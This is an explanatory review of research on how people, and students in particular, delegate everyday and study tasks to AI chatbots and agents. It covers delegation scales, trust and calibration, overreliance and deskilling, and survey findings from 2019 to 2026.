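# Delegating everyday tasks to AI: what students and others hand over, trust, and overreliance

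## The basic terms of delegation, trust and overreliance

Delegation to artificial intelligence means giving an AI system all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do alone or pass to someone else. The system may be a chatbot, which answers in text, or an AI agent, which also takes actions such as sending an email or booking a flight. Many of the people who delegate this way are students. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 64.5 percent of undergraduates used an AI chatbot at least once a week. Much of today's vocabulary comes from psychologists and engineers who, decades earlier, studied how people work alongside automated machines in cockpits, on ships and in factories.

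A student might hand four tasks to AI in one day. She asks an agent to find her tuition deadline in a folder of receipts, PDFs and financial aid records. The agent then uses her meeting notes to draft an email to a professor whose instructions she did not follow, and plans her week around three assignments, a club meeting, a shift at work and an exam. Later, a chatbot writes half of an essay for her. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech five tasks, including close versions of the first three but not the essay.

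### How much of a task changes hands

If the agent reports that tuition is due on the 15th and the student checks the date in the letter before paying, the agent has given her advice. If she rewrites the agent's draft of the email and sends it herself, they have shared the work. If the agent writes and sends the email while she is in class, she has handed over the whole task, though her request may have been identical. The essay is harder to classify because she wrote half the words, but if the chatbot chose the thesis and the order of the argument, she handed over the larger part of the work.

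Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, turned this range into a scale of four steps:

1. Human only: the person does the whole task without AI.
2. Machine in the loop: the person does most of the work, and the AI offers help when the person gets stuck or seems to have made a mistake.
3. Human in the loop: the AI performs the task and asks the person for suggestions or confirmation.
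4. AI only: once it has the task, the AI decides and acts with no human involvement.

Each of the two middle labels names the helper, so "machine in the loop" means that the human leads. Lubars and Tan used the scale to measure willingness to delegate, which is how much of a task people say they would hand over. Most answers fell on the two middle steps, so Lubars and Tan recommended that later surveys offer finer choices there. The newer Human Agency Scale, from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), covers work tasks and has five levels, from full automation to essential human involvement.

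Any such scale gives a whole task one number, and engineers ran into the trouble with that long ago. Sheridan and Verplank had devised a ten-level scale of automation for undersea teleoperation, the remote control of machines under water, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces a line from it to the current levels of driving automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the idea. They split a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, acting), and a designer can automate each of them to a different degree. The choice matters, they argued, because automation changes what people do as well as taking work off them. The student's day might look like this:

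| Task | Gathering information | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuition deadline | AI searches the folder | AI picks out the date | Student | Student pays |
| Email to professor | AI reads her notes | AI works out what to ask | Student approves the draft | AI sends |
| Plan for the week | Student lists her commitments | AI estimates the time for each | AI sets the order | Student follows the plan |
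| Half an essay | Student and AI | Mostly AI | Student and AI | Student and AI write |

The deadline and the weekly plan might well get the same number on a four-step scale, even though the agent did her reading for her in the first case and set her priorities in the second.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs everything, while an observer can only watch. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent stop and ask before each step. It also says the two lowest levels, operator and collaborator, suit people who are trying to learn a skill, which matters far more for the essay than for the folder search.

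### Trust, reliance and the ways they fail

Researchers distinguish between trusting a system and using it, which mean much the same thing in everyday speech. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance is the behaviour of using or following what the system produces. Either can occur without the other. The student may doubt the chatbot's paragraph on her second source but paste it in anyway because it is midnight. She may also trust the agent to write her email but do it herself because explaining the background would take longer.

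Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also define resolution, which is how sharply trust changes when capability changes, and specificity, which is how far a person trusts particular functions rather than the system as a whole. A student with well-calibrated, specific trust might accept the agent's answer about a date in a folder but look up every reference in the essay, while a student with poor resolution would trust both about equally.

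*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adopts a two-part definition of overreliance: following an output that is wrong, and delegating where delegation is undesirable. If the agent reads the deadline off last year's statement and the student pays late, she has overrelied in the first way. Underreliance is the opposite mistake. If the agent finds the right date but she rejects it and spends an hour in the folder because the agent once misread a receipt, she has underrelied. Researchers studying older automation call these mistakes misuse and disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when the navigation system failed. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

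According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), appropriate reliance requires telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Good results do not prove that a person does this, because someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will also get good results.

Pitts and colleagues gave 50 undergraduates 14 programming problems, each with a recommendation from an AI assistant. Eight recommendations were sound, and six contained deliberate errors. Overreliance was the share of the six bad recommendations that a student followed, underreliance was the share of the eight good ones that a student rejected, and appropriate reliance was the share of all 14 that the student handled correctly. A single reliance score may not show whether a student accepts too much or rejects too much. A student who accepted everything would score 57 percent on appropriate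 reliance, 100 percent on overreliance and zero on underreliance, while one who rejected everything would score 43 percent, zero and 100 percent.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports both errors in a question-answering study with human teams. The teams missed 3.9 percent of their chances to accept correct help, and the AI misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out right.

Automation complacency is checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. The student verifies the first three entries in her weekly plan, finds them correct and skips the rest, including the exam, which the agent has put on the wrong day. Automation bias is substituting the output for one's own search and judgement. When the agent lists the documents that mention tuition, she assumes the list is complete and never opens the revised notice it left out. The review *Complacency and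 bias in human use of automation* (2010) notes that researchers had usually studied the two separately. In practice they overlap, since a person who has stopped checking is also substituting the machine's answer for their own.

Cognitive offloading is a broader term, and most offloading is harmless. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) defines it as using physical action to reduce the mental work a task demands. Examples include setting a phone reminder and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. The student offloads when she relies on the weekly plan instead of remembering her shift at work.

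Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A student who could once structure an argument from a pile of notes, but no longer can after two years of using chatbot outlines, has been deskilled. This differs from never having learned the skill, though a first-year student who never did might write an equally weak essay in an exam. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that some deskilling matters little. Calculators slowed people's mental arithmetic, but they are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and errors usually do little harm. They worry more about language models because much else depends on the broad skills at stake, such as writing and critical reasoning, and the models are not yet reliably correct across them.

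### Wrong answers, and right answers that teach nothing

Overreliance can cause two different harms, which debates often conflate. The first comes from accepting a wrong answer, as when a student sends her professor a chatbot-drafted email that names the wrong assignment. The second comes from accepting a right answer that the person needed to work out herself. If a chatbot writes half of a student's essay, that half may be accurate and well argued, but her course set the essay so that she would practise arguing.

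A more accurate system reduces the first harm but not the second, which it may even worsen, since a tool that is nearly always right gives her fewer reasons to think a problem through. The usual measures don't detect the second harm. In the experiment by Pitts and colleagues, a student who copied all eight sound recommendations without reading them would count as relying appropriately on every one.

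Whether a correct answer does harm depends on what the person wanted from the task. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by outcomes, so a person overrelies if they lean on the model and don't get the result they wanted. By that standard, a student who has the model write an essay can be overrelying if they wanted to learn to write one, but not if they only wanted a finished file by midnight. The tuition deadline doesn't raise this problem, because few people want to get better at searching folders. One statement in Lubars and Tan's survey makes roughly this distinction, covering whether people were interested in learning to master the task, "not just in completing the task".

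Researchers can detect the second harm only by measuring unassisted performance, which is how well a person does without AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) did this and found that conversations with an AI made people less likely to believe the false claims they discussed, but built no lasting skill at judging new claims without help.

The two harms may also reinforce each other, since a person who has not learned a subject should find errors in it harder to spot. The evidence from Pitts and colleagues is mixed. Students who knew more programming handled the recommendations better overall (a correlation of 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match), mainly because they rejected fewer good ones. Their knowledge did not correlate significantly with how many bad ones they followed. With 50 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

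### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys that ask people what they would delegate are cheap and can cover many tasks. Lubars and Tan covered 100, from brushing one's teeth to deciding on airstrikes, with about five respondents per task in each of two versions of the survey. But the choices were hypothetical, and the respondents, recruited from an online marketplace for small paid jobs, were judging an unspecified AI with no track record before anyone had used a modern chatbot. Such surveys measure what people want. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) similarly notes that workers' preferences do not show what happens once an employer has put a system in place.

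Asking people what they already do gets closer to their behaviour, but they can report only what they notice. Respondents in *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025), a survey of people who learn with chatbots, did not report feeling strongly dependent on them. Yet the same paper cites a survey of 231 computer science students in which more frequent chatbot use was associated with poorer performance. Pitts and colleagues tested self-knowledge directly by comparing students' ratings of their own overreliance with the number of planted errors each had followed. The two measures correlated at 0.355, which means they shared about 13 percent of their variation (0.355 squared). This suggests that students know something about their own habits, but that a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing them.

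Conversation logs record behaviour, often during ordinary work. A researcher can compare the chatbot's text with the essay the student hands in and count the changes. Classifying what happened is harder. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) sorted 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT during quizzes. In the largest group, 66 conversations, students followed correct guidance and still got the answer wrong. In 13, a student followed incorrect advice to a wrong answer, and in another 46 the advice was correct but irrelevant. Counting those 46 as overreliance would raise the total from 13 conversations to 59. Logs also leave out what students did away from the screen, and they seldom show what students would have answered on their own.

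Experimenters can get that missing answer by recording a person's judgement before showing the AI's advice, and then recording the final judgement. For numbers, the weight of advice is the distance a person moved divided by the distance between their first answer and the AI's. If the student expects her essay to take four hours, the agent estimates ten and she sets aside seven, the weight is 3 divided by 6, or 0.5. Randomised experiments give the best evidence on cause because they assign people by chance to work with or without AI, so a later difference between the groups is unlikely to come from who chose to use it. However, the tasks are usually short and somewhat artificial. In the Pitts experiment, 43 percent of the recommendations were wrong, so the students' behaviour is a doubtful guide to how they would treat a tool that has been right all term.

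Loss of skill takes longer than a laboratory session, so studying it requires records that span months or years. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms, and found that incidents involving overreliance had increased as AI spread. But the database includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported, so it would not include a student who gradually forgets how to plan an essay. Exam results might show the decline, provided that the exams exclude AI and researchers can separate its effect from other changes over the same years. The records are also still short, because chatbots of the present kind date from late 2022. The first students to have had them for nearly all of a four-year degree graduated in 2026.

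## Which activities people would hand over, and what predicts it

In 2019, Lubars and Tan surveyed people about which tasks they would hand over to AI. Their theory was that people consider how much they want to do a task themselves (motivation), how hard it is (difficulty), what could go wrong (risk) and whether they trust the machine. They expected people to hand over difficult tasks and keep the ones they cared about. To test this, they gathered 389 tasks from AI conferences, job descriptions, news coverage and daily life, then cut the list to 100. Each respondent rated one task against statements about these factors, then placed it on the scale from "human only" (1) to "AI only" (4). Half the respondents imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking a qualified person to do it.

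Few people wanted full automation. In both halves of the survey, people most often chose to have the human lead and the AI assist. None of the 100 tasks averaged 3.5 or more, the cut-off for an overall preference for "AI only". Scheduling a business meeting with coworkers averaged 3, and explaining a cancer diagnosis to a patient averaged 1.4. These averages are rough because few people rated each task and they disagreed. Agreement among those who imagined doing the task themselves was 0.063, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They disagreed most about tasks such as cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner.

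Trust in the AI to do the task reliably correlated most strongly with how much people would delegate, at 0.52 for their own tasks and 0.59 for tasks they would give to someone else. The correlations for belief that the AI would protect their interests were slightly lower (0.48 and 0.52). For people's own tasks, trust in the AI's reliability and delegation shared only about 27 percent of their variation, so this trust did not explain most of the differences between their answers.

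The rest of the theory had less support. It predicted that people would hand over difficult tasks, but they wanted to keep those that required social skills or creativity. Risk and motivation had no significant correlation with delegation after Lubars and Tan corrected for running 25 tests. They still suspected that motivation mattered for some tasks, and compared the business meeting with reading bedtime stories to one's child. Respondents trusted the AI's ability about equally on the two (3.6 for the meeting and 3.2 for the story, out of 5) and thought the meeting riskier, yet they wanted to delegate less of the story (1.8, against 3 for the meeting). They were also much more motivated to read the story themselves (4.8, against 2.6 for the meeting). This comparison rests on so few ratings that it is little more than an illustration.

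Jin and Uchida later used the same factors to track people's preferences over three years, and two other papers summarise the findings with different emphases. *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people most readily handed over routine tasks they had little wish to do, and became more conscious of risk as they learned what AI could and couldn't do. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes a rising willingness to delegate and cites Jin and Uchida for the finding that people were more inclined to hand over difficult tasks. Both accounts can be right, since someone may delegate more as AI improves and also worry more about its mistakes.

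### Nine areas of life in 2026

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent survey that covers the kind of agent that now exists. Between April and July 2026, the researchers surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and showed each respondent one random scenario from each area, for a total of 2,601 answers. Because the same people rated every area, including travel, money and mental health, differences between areas can't be due to different people answering.

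For each scenario, respondents said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The options were none (0), a little (1), a moderate amount (2), a lot (3) and the entire amount (4).

| Area | Average (0 to 4) | Two of the five scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels; making a packing list |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages; scheduling appointments |
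| Learning | 2.26 | Making flashcards and quizzes; summarising academic papers |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes; checking for gas leaks and intruders |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Tracking a budget; cancelling unused subscriptions |
| Workplace | 1.96 | Applying for jobs; reviewing job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Keeping track of medication; planning workouts |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories or articles; editing video |
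| Mental health | 1.51 | Journaling; finding ways to cope with stress |

Even travel falls less than halfway between "a moderate amount" and "a lot". The top eight areas all lie within half a point of one another, and with 289 answers in each, a difference of a few hundredths, such as the one between travel and communication, is not meaningful. Mental health is the exception, at 0.42 points below the next area, and in 31.8 percent of cases people wanted no AI involvement.

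An average can also hide a split in responses. Personal finance had the third-highest share of people who wanted the AI to do everything (17.0 percent) and the second-highest share who wanted it to do nothing (18.7 percent). People may disagree about money, but the split may also reflect differences between the scenarios. Each respondent saw only one of the five finance scenarios, which included requests as different as cancelling a forgotten subscription and pooling all of one's bank and investment accounts. Scenarios averaged fewer than 60 answers each, too few for Wheeler and colleagues to compare single tasks with any confidence.

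The scenarios also explain why learning ranks so high. They included making flashcards, summarising papers and debugging code, which are mostly chores around studying, and none involved writing an essay for a grade. Although 29 percent of respondents were aged 18 to 24, the survey did not report students separately, so it does not show what students prefer.

These results and those from 2019 don't establish a trend, because the tasks, scales and questions differ. People rarely chose full automation in 2019, and in 2026 they chose "the entire amount" 15 percent of the time. The 2026 question asked respondents to assume that the AI could do the whole job, while respondents in 2019 had to guess whether it could.

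### What goes with wanting more automation

Wheeler and colleagues used a regression to find out which attitudes went along with wanting more automation. A regression estimates how much one answer shifts with another while holding a set of other answers fixed. Their model included trust in the AI agent, privacy concern, expected savings and costs, fear of losing fulfilment, and each person's age, gender, income, education, politics and experience with AI. It also accounted for the area of life and for each person having answered nine times.

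The coefficient for trust was 0.473. Suppose two people consider the same flight booking and match on everything else in the model, but one trusts the agent "a little" (2 on a scale of 1 to 5) and the other trusts it "a lot" (4). The model predicts that the second person will want about 0.95 points more automation (2 × 0.473), with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.05. If the first person wants the AI to do a moderate amount (2), the prediction for the second is about 2.95, just short of "a lot" (3).

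Other links were weaker. People who had already used AI for the same task wanted 0.164 points more automation, and each extra point of expected savings was associated with 0.074 points more. Wanting the AI to lead a team of humans and AI had a coefficient of 0.200, but this nearly repeats the main question, since people who want the AI to lead probably also want it to do much of the work.

Respondents also rated how worried they would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could do the task. Each extra point of worry went with 0.077 less automation, so the four points from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" went with about 0.31 less. The four points from no trust to complete trust went with about 1.89 more. The bedtime-story effect therefore appears in a larger sample, but it is small on average, perhaps because few people find tasks like writing packing lists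 fulfilling.

Trust may also explain part of the ranking. Average trust in the agent was 3.32 for travel and 2.49 for mental health. Multiplying this difference by the trust coefficient gives 0.39, a little under half of the 0.89-point difference in how much automation people wanted. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the coefficient was estimated from differences within each area, not between areas. Learning had the highest average trust (3.33) but ranked third for wanted automation.

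Surprisingly, privacy concern barely predicted whether people would hand over an activity (coefficient 0.003, confidence interval −0.036 to 0.043). Even at the ends of that interval, going from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned" would change the answer by less than 0.2. People did worry about their data, most for mental health and finance (both 3.32 out of 5) and least for learning (2.34). Creative work raised little privacy concern, but people still wanted to do much of it themselves.

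That null result shows only that, among people who already use AI, knowing how much they worry about privacy adds almost nothing to the prediction once one knows how far they trust the agent and how they answered the other questions. Privacy may still affect what people hand over. The model holds trust constant, so if a person distrusts an agent because it would see her bank statements, the effect of her privacy concern may appear under trust instead. General attitude towards AI also had no significant coefficient, possibly for the same reason. The sample also excluded anyone who avoids AI altogether because of privacy, since it required previous use.

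### Keeping the final say

Respondents trusted an AI agent working alone less (3.02) than a human worker (3.41) or a team of human and AI (3.43). When they described in their own words how the AI should do a task, some wanted to keep certain decisions for themselves. One wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another wanted it to adjust health routines on its own, except for major changes. Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy, in which the AI carries out much of the task and the person keeps authority over the steps that matter.

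It is harder to establish how many people want to hand tasks over. The researchers sorted 2,156 usable answers by what each one asked for, and an answer could fall into more than one category. Of these answers, 66.2 percent asked for help, guidance or suggestions, 48.0 percent asked the AI to do the task or produce the finished thing, and 25.6 percent asked for both. Only 8.8 percent explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule.

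The paper presents bounded autonomy as something participants often favoured, but the 8.8 percent is weak support for that. The quarter who asked for both help and execution don't establish it either, because someone could want an agent to fill in a form and explain the result without reserving any decision for themselves. The 8.8 percent is probably too low, though, because the question did not mention approval and people rarely spell out what they take for granted. A single researcher coded the answers, and respondents who wanted no AI involvement never saw the question. A survey that listed approval as an answer option would give a better figure.

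The answers differed clearly between tasks. For scheduling appointments, 76.8 percent asked the AI to carry out the work, and for translation 70.4 percent did. For support during emotional distress, 91.9 percent asked for help with thinking or company while they thought, and one person wanted a "sounding board". Some asked for evidence instead of control, such as a respondent who was content for an agent to cancel subscriptions as long as it showed proof afterwards.

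People also seem to separate how much work the AI does from how involved they are. Respondents who thought a task needed closer collaboration with the AI wanted about as much automation as those who didn't (coefficient 0.012, not significant). A student could want the agent to write an entire email and still intend to read it all. However, the collaboration question measured how much collaboration respondents thought success would require, and a person can think supervision is necessary without wanting to provide it. All of these answers are also about an imagined agent, and people may react differently to one that really acts.

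### When nobody checks

Between 26 and 29 June 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,126 US adult citizens which tasks from a list they would let AI do with no human review or oversight. Of the tasks put to the whole sample, the two most popular were negotiating the price of a major purchase and handling one's phone calls and messages, including replies, but only 28 percent chose each. A quarter would let AI decide whether they got a mortgage or loan.

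Travel ranks first in the list by Wheeler and colleagues, where the AI's task was to book a flight. In the poll, 65 percent said they definitely would not let AI fly a plane without human oversight, and 57 percent said the same about letting it drive their family on the highway. We therefore can't infer much about people's willingness to delegate from an area such as "travel" without knowing which task they had in mind and how badly it could go wrong.

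The figure for messages is close to one in the scenario survey, where people wanted the AI to do the entire task in 25.3 percent of communication answers. The similarity may be a coincidence, since those respondents all used AI, some were thinking about translation, and someone who wants an AI to do a whole task might still read the result.

Willingness to hand over a task varied far more with how often people used AI than with the task itself. Among those who used AI tools at least daily, 52 percent would let AI negotiate a major purchase unsupervised, compared with 8 percent of those who never used them. For choosing which news they see each day, the figures were 47 and 4 percent. Among parents, 69 percent of daily users would let AI teach or tutor their child in core subjects, compared with 14 percent of those who never used it. YouGov weighted its sample to match the adult citizen population,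 so it includes people who don't use AI. More than half of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents used a language model every day, so the averages in that study are probably higher than the general public's would be.

### The puzzle of emotional support

In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 30,994 adults in 35 countries. Their results seem to contradict the American scenario survey. Mental health came last of nine areas in that survey, but companion and mental-health advisor came first and second of four social roles in this one. Respondents agreed or disagreed with one statement about each role, and the content of those statements explains much of the difference.

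| Role | What respondents said they would do | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | Use an AI companion for support in day-to-day tasks | 75.7% |
| Mental-health advisor | Talk through a minor mental health challenge with an AI service such as a chatbot | 60.6% |
| Teacher | Let an AI teacher teach their child | 49.8% |
| Doctor | Let an AI doctor diagnose them | 45.3% |

The mental-health statement in the international survey was about using AI at all, and for a *minor* problem, while Wheeler and colleagues asked Americans how much of the task they wanted AI to do. Someone who would talk to a chatbot after a bad week but wouldn't want it to do more than "a little" counts as a yes in the international survey and scores 1 out of 4 in the American one. In the American survey, 31.8 percent of the mental-health answers were "none", so 68.2 percent accepted at least some AI involvement,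 slightly more than the 60.6 percent in the international survey.

The remaining difference is in rank, which depends on the other activities in each survey. The international survey compared a chat about a minor problem with a medical diagnosis and the teaching of one's own child. The American survey compared journaling and emotional distress with packing lists and restaurant recommendations. Its physical-health scenarios were also mostly mild, such as tracking daily steps or planning workouts, which may be why physical health ranked above mental health there while the AI doctor came last in the international survey. Journaling is also an odd task to hand over entirely, because a person who writes to work out what she feels gets little from having someone else write it.

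The companion statement is ambiguous. Support "in day-to-day tasks" describes an assistant at least as well as a friend, and Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have read it in many ways. They had expected lonely people to be the keenest, but the predicted share who would accept an AI companion differed by only 0.2 percentage points between low and high loneliness. That is about what one would expect if many respondents were picturing help with errands. The parents in the YouGov poll answered a plainer question, and 69 percent said they definitely would not let AI be their child's main friend or companion.

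Time and place could also explain some of the gap. The international answers date from July and August 2023. Willingness to use an AI mental-health advisor ranged across countries from 33.0 to 85.9 percent, so a single-country sample could easily differ from the average. Stated reluctance also doesn't always stop people from using AI this way. In the YouGov poll, 13 percent of Americans, and 23 percent of those under 30, said they had confided in a chatbot about a problem or secret they had told nobody else.

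### Does trust make people delegate?

Trust also mattered in the 35-country data, where Yankouskaya and colleagues asked about trust in online information rather than trust in AI. It was the strongest predictor among the personal attitudes they tested. The predicted share who would let an AI doctor diagnose them rose from 30.4 percent among people with low trust (one standard deviation below the average) to 54.5 percent among people with high trust (one above). The paper describes the trust scale inconsistently, with the top score meaning complete trust but higher scores meaning less trust. The direction of the effect is therefore somewhat uncertain, although a positive link would fit the other surveys.

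An estimated 49.3 percent of men and 34.8 percent of women would accept the AI doctor, and women were less willing in all four roles. After adjustment for individual attitudes and gender, willingness differed by almost 30 percentage points between countries, with Egypt among the highest and France among the lowest. People who accepted AI in one role tended to accept it in the others. The role, the measured attitudes and gender together explained about 14 percent of the variation in answers. Allowing for stable differences between individuals and between countries raised that to 58 percent, so much of the variation comes from differences between people and countries that the survey did not measure.

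Trust and willingness to delegate are consistently linked, but this doesn't show that trust causes willingness. Each of these surveys measured both in one questionnaire, and people who like technology will tend to give high answers to both. The order of the questions could also strengthen the link. Wheeler and colleagues asked about trust after asking how much automation people wanted, so some people may have reported a level of trust that fitted their earlier answer. In the 2019 survey, the trust statements came immediately before the delegation question. Since the link appeared with either order, the order alone probably didn't create it, but a general fondness for AI could have produced it in both surveys. The later survey did adjust for general attitude, though it measured this with only a single question.

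Delegating could also increase trust, because people who often delegate tasks to AI see it succeed. The large gap between daily users and non-users in the YouGov poll fits this explanation as well as it fits the idea that people who already trust AI are more likely to start using it.

A better test records what people believe before they choose whether to delegate. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports such a test with 240 US adults, who made 30 choices each, or 7,200 in all. The tasks were spotting grammar errors, planning one-day trips and answering questions about pictures. Each time, participants either answered themselves or let a simulated AI answer for them, and part of their pay depended on how well they did. After each round they saw the correct answer, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the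 next one right and how confident they were in themselves.

People who thought the AI was more likely to be right were more likely to delegate their next choice to it. If someone who gives the AI a 50 percent chance of being right delegates half the time, the estimates imply that an equally self-confident person who gives it a 70 percent chance would delegate about 59 percent of the time on the same kind of question. Higher self-confidence predicted less delegation, and a 20-point rise would lower the first person's rate to about 42 percent. The 2019 survey found no significant link between people's confidence in their own ability and how much of their own tasks they would delegate, so people may delegate less when they feel confident without reporting this in a questionnaire.

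This makes it less likely that the link between trust and delegation only reflects a tendency to tick high numbers, though it does not prove that trust leads people to delegate. Biswas and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy for each kind of task (30 percent for grammar, 60 for travel and 90 for pictures) but did not randomly assign people's beliefs, so some other trait might shape both belief and choice. Expecting a correct answer is also only one part of trust, and the experiment involved no personal data and no harm worse than a smaller bonus.

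People can also become more willing to delegate without trusting the AI more. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants worked through a series of video-based tasks and said how far they would delegate each one. The odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22 percent with each further task, while trust showed no corresponding trend. The paper presents this result as exploratory and offers several explanations, including that participants had grown comfortable with the AI or were getting tired. If tiredness is the reason, a questionnaire filled in at leisure will miss one of the more common motives for delegating.

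The choices in the surveys were also hypothetical, so nobody had to explain a task to an agent or wait while it worked. Wheeler and colleagues came closest to attaching a cost by asking what people would pay for an automated version of each task. The largest one-off sum anyone entered was $200,000, but the median was $10 and more than a quarter of the answers were zero. The median was $5 for travel, the area people most wanted to automate, and $15 for workplace tasks, which ranked sixth of nine.

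## What students hand over, in study and in daily life

Surveys of students mostly cover what they have already done with AI, so they measure real delegation more closely than questions about an imagined agent do. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 94 percent of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates polled in December 2025 had used generative AI to help with assessed work. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) cites a survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation in which 57 percent of US undergraduates used AI every week.

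Neither number measures how much those students handed over. The 94 percent includes both students who once asked a chatbot to explain a concept and students who submitted an essay it wrote. To tell them apart, a survey has to measure what share of their work students use AI for (the breadth of delegation) or how much of each piece the AI does (its depth).

### From a little help to most of the work

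The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 how much of their schoolwork they did with a chatbot's help (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). One in ten said all or most of it, 21 percent said some, 23 percent said a little, and 45 percent said they did not use chatbots for schoolwork. Nearly one in five of those who used chatbots for schoolwork therefore did all or most of it with their help.

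Teenagers from poorer households were more likely to do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot. The share was 20 percent in households earning less than $30,000 a year, 7 percent in those earning $75,000 or more, and 15 percent in households in between. These teenagers may be using chatbots in place of tutors, or of parents with time to help, but the survey did not test this.

In the British survey, by contrast, students from better-off households were more likely to have used AI to generate text (59 percent, against 51 percent of the rest). The results don't necessarily conflict, because the British question was about whether students had used AI at all and the American one was about how much of their work involved it. A survey that counted only users could easily miss a group that uses AI for nearly everything.

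Breadth doesn't reveal depth, though. A girl who asks a chatbot to explain every maths exercise before solving it herself does all her maths homework with AI, but she hands over very little of it. A Chinese poll came closer to measuring depth. 刘, 程 and colleagues (2026), in *超九成受访大学生将AI作为“全能学伴”*, describe answers from 1,032 university students to a questionnaire by the newspaper China Youth Daily. Students chose the description that best fitted how they used AI for study:

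| How the student works with AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Takes ideas only and does all the core work alone | 25.5% |
| Has AI organise material, then writes the core content | 36.4% |
| Has AI write a first draft, then revises it heavily | 26.7% |
| Makes small changes to AI text and uses it | 9.6% |
| Uses complete AI text almost unchanged | 1.7% |

Only 18 students chose the last answer. But 38 percent of the sample had AI write the first draft, and even students who revise heavily may keep that draft's thesis and structure. The newspaper did not explain how it recruited respondents, so these percentages are only a rough guide to Chinese students in general.

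One answer per student also doesn't show how much a student's use of AI varies between tasks. Liu Jiahao, an aircraft manufacturing student interviewed by the newspaper, had AI lay out the reasoning for a structural mechanics problem but did the modelling, calculation and checking himself. On a programming assignment, he copied the AI's code outright, and the code's results did not match his measurements.

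### Two figures for unedited AI text

The British survey has asked about depth every year since 2024, but a mistake in the 2025 edition makes the trend easy to misread. In its executive summary, Freeman (2025), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, wrote that 18 percent of students had included AI-generated text directly in their work. The 2026 edition puts the 2025 figure at 8 percent. The survey offered three separate answers about AI text, and students could tick as many as applied:

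| What students had ever done in assessed work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text with AI and edited it themselves | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Generated text with AI and edited it with a digital tool | 5% | 18% | 17% |
| Included AI text directly | 3% | 8% | 12% |

The 18 percent belongs to the middle row. Freeman correctly describes it later in the 2025 report as the share of students who used edited AI text, but the summary applied it to unedited text. Freeman also noted that more students put AI text directly into assessments than considered this acceptable, which fits only the 8 percent figure. In 2025, 8 percent had used unedited text and 6 percent thought it acceptable, whereas 18 percent had used digitally edited text and 21 percent thought that acceptable.

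The share rose from 8 to 12 percent, although comparing the 2025 summary with the 2026 report would wrongly suggest a fall from 18 to 12. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a rise that large, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. Approval rose faster than use, from 6 to 15 percent.

The question asked what students had ever done, so the 12 percent includes students who pasted in a paragraph once. It also includes some who were following instructions. Stephenson and Armstrong point out that universities increasingly teach and assess AI skills, and a student who includes AI text because the assignment requires it has not cheated.

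### Wishes and habits

Students might be handing over less to AI than they would like. *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (Dan, 2026) tested this with 44 students on Georgia Tech's online master's course in computer science. They rated 12 academic tasks on a five-step scale, once for how much AI should ideally do and once for how much they had it do in practice.

On most tasks, students wanted more help from AI than they took. The gap was small for summarising and for debugging code, where students can check the result by running it. It was large for study plans, flashcards and finding learning resources, even though students mostly had no concerns about using AI for these. They may have found that the plans weren't good enough, which is Dan's interpretation.

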